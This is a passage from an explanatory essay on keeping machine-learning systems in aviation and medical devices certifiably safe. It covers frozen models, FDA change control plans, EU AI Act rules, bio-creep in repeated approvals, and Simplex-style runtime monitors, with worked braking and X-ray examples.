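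Describing the 2025 proposal in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers are to train models offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process, while operators watch for falling performance. EASA qualifies the ban with "at this stage", so it may reconsider. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Many neural networks would fail that standard even if they did not change in service.

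EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in flight, because developers can train a model this way in a simulator and freeze it before release. The agency's announcement mentions no change to the rule on learning in operation. The draft may be more flexible on risk. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, within firm limits.

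Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show compliance. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for this, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024 the FAA listed its date as to be determined. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025, lists the two bodies' joint working group among the contributors to EASA's guidance but gives no publication date for the standard.

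There is little public evidence of learned functions in certified service. Dubois's undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* reported that the first applications might appear within 12 months, starting with runway-overrun warnings and followed by traffic detection. In September 2026 EASA still described AI assistance to aircrew as under exploration and named no approved product. The closest precedent may be ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. According to the FAA, its standards use weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Computers worked out that logic beforehand, and it does not change in flight.

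### A frozen model in a changing world

The main objection to this position is that the parameters stay the same while the world changes. Suppose the altitude detector misses one low approach in 1,000 when the authority approves it. Some years later, 2% of the approaches that should set off the alert cross solar farms, where the detector misses one in ten. Its overall miss rate is now about three in 1,000 (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1), three times the rate the authority accepted. The manufacturer may have the pictures it needs to retrain the detector within a month, but if approval of a new version takes a year, crews will keep flying with a detector known to be worse. If each approval is expensive, the manufacturer may also save up improvements for one large release, which makes the wait longer.

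The FAA replies that designers must consider, before approval, the conditions that a model will meet over the product's whole life. This should prevent some surprises, though few designers in the 1990s would have anticipated solar farms. If conditions change later, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme handles the change, as it would for a conventional system. Data from service can show how well the product is working and how urgently it needs correction. In the meantime, the operator could stop relying on the alert over mapped solar farms. Crews would lose the alert on 2% of those approaches and keep the original miss rate on the rest.

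This reply is persuasive for a warning that crews can manage without for a while, but much weaker for a function the aircraft needs throughout the flight. It also depends on somebody noticing the change, which is a separate problem.

Approving updates faster is a better remedy for slow approval than letting a model learn in operation, which would not be safe. A detector that adjusted itself might handle solar farms within days, but it might also get worse over wheat, and nobody would have tested the change. EASA encourages developers to automate the building and testing of new versions, which would shorten their part of the work, although people still have to collect and label independent test pictures. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often a manufacturer can update a model, and it wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, but its 2024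 roadmap does not yet provide them.

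## Approve the changes in advance

Medical device regulators can already approve a plan for future updates together with the device itself. The manufacturer then doesn't have to apply again before releasing an update that fits the plan and passes its tests, which shortens the wait for a new version.

### One review for many updates

The main argument for this approach is that patients benefit from improvements sooner. For example, software can check chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which are dangerous because they can deliver food into a lung. If the hospitals using it X-ray 10,000 misplaced tubes a year, and a retrained version would flag 94% of them instead of 90%, a six-month review by the authority would mean 200 fewer correct flags (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.5). Radiologists would still read those images, but perhaps hours later. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*,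 a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, predicts regulatory bottlenecks of this kind if manufacturers have no well-designed plans.

The authority can also use its time better. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American regulators evaluate a device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. If a manufacturer retrained its software every three months, reviewers would see twelve applications in three years, describing much the same methods for collecting images, labelling them and calculating the results. With a plan, they can examine those methods once and more thoroughly.

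A less obvious advantage is that the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the test results. If a later version does badly on one measure, the manufacturer can't switch to another on which it looks better.

However, this approach is only as good as the limits and tests in the plan, so a mistake in the first review has more serious consequences. If the reviewers fail to notice that the test set contains hardly any children, every update will go through the same inadequate test, and no authority will see the results before release.

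### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019. Congress gave them a specific legal basis in December 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Normally a manufacturer needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C removes that requirement for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has accepted.

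The section covers two routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Many other devices need only clearance, known as a 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA also accepts plans for new types of device that have no predicate.

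Congress set two limits on advance approval. The device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes the planned changes, so a company can't sell a weak first version on the promise of improving it. And only the version that the FDA cleared or approved can serve as a predicate, not one that the manufacturer has since changed under its plan. Otherwise a competitor could win clearance by showing that its device matches a version that no authority had reviewed.

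*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) explains how to write a plan and describes its three recommended parts in detail. The current edition, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding.

The first part, the **description of modifications**, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a few, each specific enough to test. The changes may improve performance through retraining, add new sources of the same kind of input, such as another model of scanner, or adapt the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

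The **modification protocol** sets out the work for each change under four headings:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt retraining.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, pass marks and statistical tests. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified one.
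- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will release the update, inform users and monitor the results. One question in the guidance is whether it has a plan for going back to the previous version.

A table links each change to the methods that apply to it, much like the traceability that engineers maintain between requirements and tests.

In the third part, the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests address those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For instance, retraining for a new scanner and adding patient age as an input might each be harmless alone but cause errors together if the hospitals with the new scanner record ages differently.

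A manufacturer can't use a plan to change a device's intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for) too hard to judge in advance. The guidance gives the example of software that analyses pictures of skin lesions. The manufacturer may add two smartphones if their cameras meet the specifications in its plan. But it needs a new application to use a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or to release a version for patients, because the existing device is meant for healthcare providers.

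In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains its feeding-tube software to recognise a collapsed lung as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer still needs to submit a new application because the plan did not include it. If the manufacturer released the new version without one, the FDA could seize the product or seek a court order.

### Retraining for a new X-ray machine

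The feeding-tube software is one of the FDA's hypothetical cases. The manufacturer has validated it for certain X-ray machines. In its plan, the manufacturer proposes retraining the software to find more misplaced tubes and adding support for other machines. The FDA does not specify performance figures, so suppose that the original version flags 90% of misplaced tubes and wrongly flags 10% of correctly placed ones.

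The manufacturer collects images from the old machines and from a new model. Clinicians label them by the method in the protocol, and the manufacturer locks part of the set away for testing. It then retrains the network to produce version 2. The test set contains 800 misplaced tubes from the old machines, 800 from the new model, and 2,000 correctly placed tubes from the old machines.

| Test | The plan requires | Version 2 | Outcome |
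|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes flagged, old machines | Lower confidence limit above 90% | 94% (limit 92.6%) | Pass |
| Correct tubes wrongly flagged, old machines | Upper confidence limit below 12% | 10.5% (limit 11.6%) | Pass |
| Difference in misplaced tubes flagged, old machines minus new | Whole confidence interval within 4 points either way | 3 points (interval 0.8 to 5.2) | Fail |

A real plan would also include tests for different groups of patients and for false flags on the new machine. Each confidence limit allows for luck in the choice of test images. The measured difference for version 2, 94% against 91%, is within the four-point limit, but it fails the last test because, with only 800 images from each source, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 5.2 points. If version 2 had flagged 93% on the new machine, it would have passed, with an interval from about −1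 to 3 points. Because this is the first update, the original and the previous version are the same device. From version 3 onwards, the manufacturer would have to compare each new version with both.

The FDA expects a plan to state that, after a failure like this, the manufacturer will record the failure and not implement that change. If the plan lists the two changes separately, with separate tests, the manufacturer could still release version 2 for the old machines, and hospitals with the new machine would have to wait.

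The manufacturer may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital sending its images in the wrong format. The manufacturer should not keep drawing new test images until the software passes, since even a poor version will eventually do so by chance. Nor can it widen the margin from four points to six by itself, because the FDA generally has to review any change to the plan. The same applies to the labelling method. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, a manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. It therefore needs a new application, even though the plan lists the change to the software.

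### The European rule

The EU's AI Act defines which updates require a fresh assessment. Before putting a high-risk AI system on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (Article 3(23)). Recital 128 mentions a new operating system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance.

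Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if its current user simply continues to use it. But changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For the feeding-tube software, the result would often be the same as in the United States. The provider could retrain the software as planned, but would need a new assessment to add detection of collapsed lungs, because that changes the intended purpose.

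The Act is much less specific than the FDA about what a plan must contain. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. A provider might write only that it will "retrain on new hospital data and maintain accuracy", and the Act does not make clear whether that is enough. If it is, the exception could cover almost any update. The paper presents the FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow.

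An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has given providers more time. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Those devices also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, where an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models stay fixed. The proposed reform would introduce predetermined change control plans in the EU as well.

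### How manufacturers use the plans

Most manufacturers of AI devices have not used a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Fifteen of the plans were for radiology devices, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. Radiology also has by far the most AI devices, so these counts do not show that its manufacturers are more likely than others to use a plan.

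The 2024 figure may understate interest, because the FDA did not issue its final guidance until December of that year. But in a *JAMA Health Forum* study of 2023 to 2025, Dabek and colleagues also concluded that most manufacturers do not use plans, and called this a "missed opportunity". RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

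One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. The paper on the European reform points out that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them. A company with a mature product may know it will need to support more scanners, but a company with a new one may not yet know which mistakes its model will make in other hospitals. If it guesses wrong, it has done the work on the plan and still has to submit a new application.

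*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The developers updated its diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had accepted with the original device. Version 2 had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they also had to show that version 2 was no worse than the original, within an agreed margin, in subgroups of patients.

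Fibresolve is a fixed model. *AEGIS*, which counts more than 1,500 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to June 2026, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what the software may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an accepted plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

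Learning in operation is also hard in practice under such a plan, because before each change takes effect the software has to test itself on new cases whose right answers have been established. For feeding tubes, clinicians must label the images, so the software would have to wait for them each time. Automatic updates are more realistic where the answer arrives without extra work. For example, a monitor that predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall within the hour can soon compare its prediction with the reading.

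### How small losses add up

A series of updates can make a device unacceptable even if each update is acceptable on its own. Manufacturers often test whether a new version is "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the old one by more than a small margin. They need a margin because a finite test can't prove that two versions are exactly equal. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and each version of the feeding-tube software is compared only with the one before. The share of misplaced tubes it flags could fall by one point with each update, from 90% to 85% after five. Every update would meet the criterion, but the software would miss 500 more tubes a year out of 10,000 misplaced ones.

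This gradual loss is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where researchers may likewise compare each new drug with the previous one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied how it could arise with AI devices. The risk is greater than with drugs because a manufacturer can update software quickly and easily. Bio-creep may also go unnoticed because, according to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline, which is not a reportable event.

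The FDA's advice to compare each version with the original as well as the last one prevents the simplest form of bio-creep. With a margin of one point against the original, the software could never fall below 89%. However, later updates can still undo an improvement. Suppose the first update raises the share from 90% to 94%, and the next five lower it to 93, 92, 91, 90 and 89%. The software has again lost five points over five updates, yet each of the five passes both comparisons because it is within one point of the version before it and no more than one point below the original. A plan could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best earlier one.

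Repeated testing creates another problem, because any test can be wrong. Suppose a test lets through 5% of the versions that are worse than the margin allows. If a manufacturer submits 20 such versions over the years, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, giving each an error rate of 0.25%. The chance that any bad version gets through is then about 5%. But to keep the same 80% chance of approving a good version, each test would need roughly twice as many images.

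Feng and colleagues propose two approval policies that control such errors over the whole series of updates:

- **aACP-BAC** limits the expected number of bad approvals. The letters BAC stand for "bad approval count".
- **aACP-BABR** limits bad approvals as a proportion of all approvals. It sets a similar limit for the benchmark versions, with which later ones are compared.

The policies use three statistical methods. In alpha-investing, the policy has a budget for errors. Each test uses some of it and each approval restores some, so a manufacturer that keeps submitting poor versions faces stricter tests. Group-sequential testing lets the manufacturer examine the results at planned points while data are still coming in, with thresholds adjusted for the repeated looks. Gatekeeping puts the comparisons in a fixed order, and a version reaches the next comparison only if it passes the one before.

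Feng and colleagues used simulations to compare these policies with simpler ones that had no guarantee about errors. Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simpler policies. The two new policies controlled it without greatly reducing the number of good updates they approved. This is encouraging, since a policy could also avoid bio-creep by approving almost nothing, which would defeat the purpose of a plan. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a statistical test of each change and an assessment of the changes' cumulative effect, but sets no limit on the chance of error over a series of updates.

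The guarantees depend on a condition that hospitals may not meet. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), explains that the earlier methods control the error rate only if all the data come independently from the same distribution throughout. That is no longer true when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or begins to treat different patients, yet such changes are among the main reasons for updating the software. The paper studies how to design policies that control errors when the data shift, and it allows for manufacturers that change how they develop new versions in response to past results. A plan that relies on the earlier guarantees would therefore need a way to detect changes in the data and to stop approving updates until the manufacturer has collected new test cases.

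## Bound the learner with a simpler component that can be verified

A manufacturer that freezes its model, or follows an approved plan for updating it, still has to test every new version of the learned component. Engineers can avoid much of this testing by leaving the learned component unproven and certifying a simpler component placed between it and the machine. The simpler component overrules any command that would put the machine in a state it cannot recover from.

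### Why verify something else

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is allowed no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A tester relying on flight alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a learned controller meets this limit. That would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years, and the count would restart from zero if the network were retrained.

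A component that only checks whether a vehicle can still stop consists of a few lines of arithmetic and a command to brake, so engineers can verify it by older methods. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

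The same reasoning could even allow learning in operation. The FAA's difficulty was that nobody can qualify each version of a model that keeps changing. That isn't necessary here, because the check on stopping distance remains valid when the network's parameters change.

The learned controller still has to be reasonably good. Suppose it proposes something dangerous once in 100 hours, and the protection around it fails once in 100,000 interventions. There would then be one accident in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate of one in a billion. If the controller errs only once in 10,000 hours, the combination meets the target, and a tester can support the claim about the controller with about 30,000 failure-free hours. This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent. They may not be, since fog can cause the network to err and also blind the sensor that the protection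 relies on. EASA's Issue 02 does not relax the requirements for a model because it has such protection.

### How the Simplex architecture works

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described the basic design, called Simplex, in the mid-1990s. It is one form of runtime assurance, in which a system checks commands for safety while it operates. Simplex has a learned or otherwise unverified controller, a monitor, a verified fallback controller, and a switch. Several times a second, they go through these steps:

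1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the action would lead to. The state is the set of numbers that matter for safety, such as position and speed.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from that next state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the proposed action on unaltered. If not, it sends the fallback's command instead.

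The states that pass the check form the recoverable set. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. Write x for the present state, a for the learned controller's action, b for the fallback's action, F(x, a) for the predicted next state, and R for the recoverable set. The switching condition is then:

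use a if F(x, a) lies in R; otherwise use b

A vehicle that starts in R never leaves R. Either the monitor has confirmed that the learned action leads to another state in R, or the fallback acts, and R contains only states that the fallback can handle from then on. This result depends on F predicting the vehicle's motion correctly, but not on how the learned controller chooses its actions.

For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out R in advance and store it as a formula. For a complicated one, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre before each decision and check that it ends somewhere safe. A car can end its manoeuvre at rest, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it might end by circling clear of obstacles. Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a stored formula, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

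With simulation, even the program that plans the manoeuvre can be unverified. The monitor checks each plan before accepting it, and the vehicle follows the last accepted plan if the planner fails to find another.

Designers must also decide when the learned controller gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the state is recoverable, the vehicle may repeatedly brake and accelerate, which wears out parts and alarms passengers. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as the vehicle stopping or an operator performing a reset.

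Another remedy is a filter that changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires, instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters intervene smoothly but need more computing. However, the more recent *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that a common kind of filter also switches rapidly, and recommends Simplex where computing power is limited and decisions are urgent.

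### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle across a factory yard at v = 10 m/s. The fallback is to brake. The brakes take τ = 0.5 seconds to respond, during which the vehicle keeps its speed, and then slow it at a rate of c = 4 m/s². The distance it needs is:

vτ + v²/(2c) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m

The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance for which the obstacle is at least this far away. The monitor has to act before the obstacle is 17.5 metres away, because at ten decisions a second the vehicle covers a metre between decisions.

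Suppose the obstacle is 19 metres ahead. If the network's action is to hold speed, the vehicle will be 18 metres away at the next decision and will need 17.5 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the action. If the network's action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle will be travelling at 10.2 m/s and will need 18.1 metres to stop, but it will have slightly less than 18. The monitor therefore blocks the action, and the vehicle brakes and stops with 1.5 metres to spare.

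These figures assume perfect sensors and dry ground. In practice, the monitor must check every next state consistent with the possible errors, and accept the action only if all those states are recoverable. Each row of the table adds one allowance to those above it.

| Allowance | Distance needed when the speedometer reads 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5 m |
| The true speed may be 5% higher | 19.0 m |
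| The obstacle may be 1 m nearer than measured | 20.0 m |
| The brakes may respond 0.3 s later | 23.2 m |
| The ground may be wet, with braking at 3 m/s² | 27.8 m |

On a dry day the monitor will now stop the vehicle about 10 metres earlier than it has to. The vehicle can still approach a loading bay if the network slows it down first. At 3 m/s, with the same allowances, it needs only 5.2 metres. If nobody trained the network to slow down in time, the fallback will intervene at every bay, and the vehicle will be safe but nearly useless. An update to the network can cause the same problem, so engineers still have to revalidate that the vehicle can do its work, even if they don't have to repeat the safety proof.

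### The aviation standard

The recommended practice in aviation is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), was meant to help makers of unmanned aircraft give the civil aviation authority evidence of safe flight. The revised edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to the usual assurance during design.

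The standard surrounds an "unassured or complex function" with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These surrounding parts must meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment. The function inside them may be a commercial product whose source code the buyer has never seen. The 2021 edition also lets manufacturers upgrade that function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, which is the main attraction for anyone who retrains a network often.

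ASTM's worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network for adaptive flight control. It wrote the practice with unmanned aircraft in mind, though parts may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. An authority still has to accept the result when a developer follows the practice. The FAA has at least taken part in the discussion, as one of its staff wrote a paper with engineers from Boeing and the German Aerospace Center on the thinking behind a revision (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues).

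### Three flight programmes

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has no learned component, and the unverified controller it bounds is the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts collisions using precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last instant before a predicted collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

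In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which may explain why preventing collisions comes last. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery.

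Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force, which approves its own aircraft, began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron had tested it first. The Air Force accepted a monitor and one fixed manoeuvre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* described it as still being expanded and upgraded. The record is good evidence that a verified fallback can rescue an aircraft from an unpredictable controller, though human pilots and neural networks may fail in different ways.

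**The F-15.** NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System did learn in operation. In the 2000s NASA flew it on a modified F-15 to test whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. If a tail surface jams, the aircraft no longer responds as its control program predicts. The network measured the difference between the predicted and actual response and kept adjusting its parameters in flight to correct for it.

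A limiter sat between the network and the controls. It let the network's correction move freely only within a narrow band, and the band could drift only slowly. If the correction stayed at the edge of the band for too long, the aircraft returned to its conventional control program. The pilot could also switch the experiment off.

In a 2007 report for NASA, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes described flights with a simulated jammed tail surface. With the network adapting, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilot tended to overcorrect in roll, rocking the aircraft from side to side. The limiter could bound the network's influence but could not ensure that its correction was good. NASA had approved research flights of a single aircraft within a restricted range of altitudes and speeds, but no civil authority certified the adaptive controller for service.

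The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to fly learned agents, programs trained to choose manoeuvres largely by reinforcement learning in simulation. Conventional software on board holds the agent's commands within limits and disengages the agent if it exceeds them. Safety pilots can also take over at any time.

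In April 2024 DARPA announced that the aircraft had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet, and DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The developers could hardly have revised the agents so often if each version had needed the full assurance of a certified autopilot. But the Air Force approved test flights with pilots on board, so the programme does not show that the limits would have been enough without pilots.

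### What the monitor needs to know

Runtime assurance suits all three aircraft because each has a known way to escape danger and instruments that measure how close the danger is. Many learned components are used where one or both of these are missing.

A fallback that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. Braking to a halt is sensible in a factory yard but not in the fast lane of a motorway. Fallbacks can also conflict. If an unmanned aircraft is about both to hit the ground and to leave its permitted airspace, a system that deals with the more critical danger first may save the aircraft by flying it over the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated designs that handle the two dangers together, but these cost more and take longer to develop. If the fallback can do the whole job well enough, engineers should use it and leave out the learned component.

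Diagnostic software can fall back on giving no answer. The feeding-tube software, for example, could leave a doubtful X-ray to the radiologist. It is hard to decide when it should do so, because a sensor can measure whether an obstacle is less than 17.5 metres away but not whether the tube is in the lung. To check the software's answer, a monitor would have to find the tube in the picture, and a program that could do that reliably would make the learned component unnecessary.

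The camera-based altitude detector has the same problem. A monitor could easily compare its output with the height from a radio altimeter, but the camera is meant to replace the altimeter. In general, a monitor for learned perception needs another source of information about what is being perceived, and the learned component is often used because no other source was available or affordable.

A monitor with a clear rule can also fail because of poor sensing. Suppose a neural network supplies the delivery vehicle's monitor with the distance to the obstacle. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the monitor has no distance to check, and the vehicle can hit her even though the monitor's arithmetic is correct.

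The US Air Force has run into this problem with its system for preventing collisions between aircraft. AFRL reported that flight tests in 2017 had shown that the system was suitable for operations, but that it could not go into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link to share their positions. The system needs current positions because other aircraft move and, unlike terrain, cannot be mapped in advance.

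### Replies for learned perception

The monitor's task is often simpler than the learned component's. The network may have to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist to predict where each will go, but the monitor only has to detect that something solid is in the way. A radar or laser scanner can measure the distance to it without learned classification. This is a good solution for vehicles where the extra sensor is practical, but crude sensors also react to steam and plastic bags. If designers suppress the resulting false alarms, they may also suppress or delay the response to a real danger, as the interlock on Uber's test car did.

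A monitor can also check properties that any correct answer must have, without knowing the answer. An aircraft cannot pass from above 500 feet to below and back again within a tenth of a second, so a detector that switches from "not low" to "low" and back that quickly must be wrong at least once. This check takes very little computation, but it cannot catch consistent errors, such as a detector that outputs "not low" on every frame of a long approach over snow.

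Recent work applies such checks to several stages of a robot's perception and action. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. The arm uses a camera to build a cloud of points on the object's surface, and chooses where to grip. Its developers wrote 20 requirements, which cover such things as whether the point cloud is valid, where the gripper makes contact and how much force it applies. They proved some properties in advance and used separate monitors to check requirements at runtime.

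The monitors could detect faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, both in simulation and on a physical testbed. The physical tests also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not account for the limits of real hardware. The experiment therefore supports using monitors to detect anticipated faults. It provides much less evidence about how often a monitor would miss an unexpected failure. In addition, a valid point cloud can still lead the arm to a bad grip.

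Other cases in the same report combine methods. An underwater vehicle follows pipes using neural networks that interpret sonar images. Its engineers verified properties of the networks and used calculations during operation to predict which states the vehicle could reach, given uncertainty about its surroundings. In a simulated factory, a monitor checked only the distance between an overhead robot and a person. That monitor is the easiest to trust, but its task is much closer to the braking example than to interpreting an image.

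Where no measurement can settle the matter, designers may use a person as the fallback, as F3269 permits. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype adviser for hospital emergency departments. It applies rules written by clinicians to suggest diagnoses and tests, and a clinician makes the final judgement. The clinician can examine the patient, so the decision rests on more than the program's output. A person is a much weaker fallback when time is short, as it was for the Uber operator, or when they can see only the answer they are supposed to check. Even trained pilots sometimes cannot recover their own aircraft, which is why Auto GCAS exists.

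The system can also switch to the fallback when an input looks unlike the training data. This needs no second measurement of the hazard, but it replaces a check on physical danger with a statistical estimate of how unfamiliar the input is.

Engineers do not always build in limits, even where they could. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 31 conventional controllers with 31 that use AI, all modelled in Simulink, a common design tool. The conventional models use explicit blocks to limit signals such as the current to a motor. These blocks were largely absent from the AI models, although the 13 practitioners in an accompanying survey expected to find them.

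Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that developers now handle safety in training rather than in visible structure, which makes it harder to trace. For example, a reinforcement-learning developer may penalise the controller for exceeding a limit, which makes a breach less likely but does not prevent it. The models they studied came from research repositories, software examples and competitions, so certified products may be better protected. But a developer who starts from one of these models and adds no limits has nothing outside the network to certify.

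## Keep the safety argument current while the system operates

A frozen model, a plan for updates and a verified monitor all depend on assumptions that engineers make before the system enters service. The builders of a delivery vehicle's monitor assume that the vehicle will brake at a certain rate, and the makers of feeding-tube software assume that next year's X-rays will resemble those in their test set. Supporters of the fourth position want engineers to write these assumptions down, check them for as long as the system runs, and correct the safety case when one fails. They would let the system keep its approval only while the safety case remains valid.

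### Why a single approval goes out of date

When an authority approves a system, it accepts an argument that the system is safe enough, given its test results and the conditions it is expected to meet. Some of these premises can become false while the certificate stays valid, as in the example of the altitude detector and the solar farms. If the operator has recorded each premise and keeps measuring whether it holds, somebody will notice when it fails and know which conclusions depended on it.

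Engineers can also use the record to work out which test results an update could affect, even if no change control plan covers that update. Some faults appear only in service, because no developer can drive enough miles before release to encounter every rare event.

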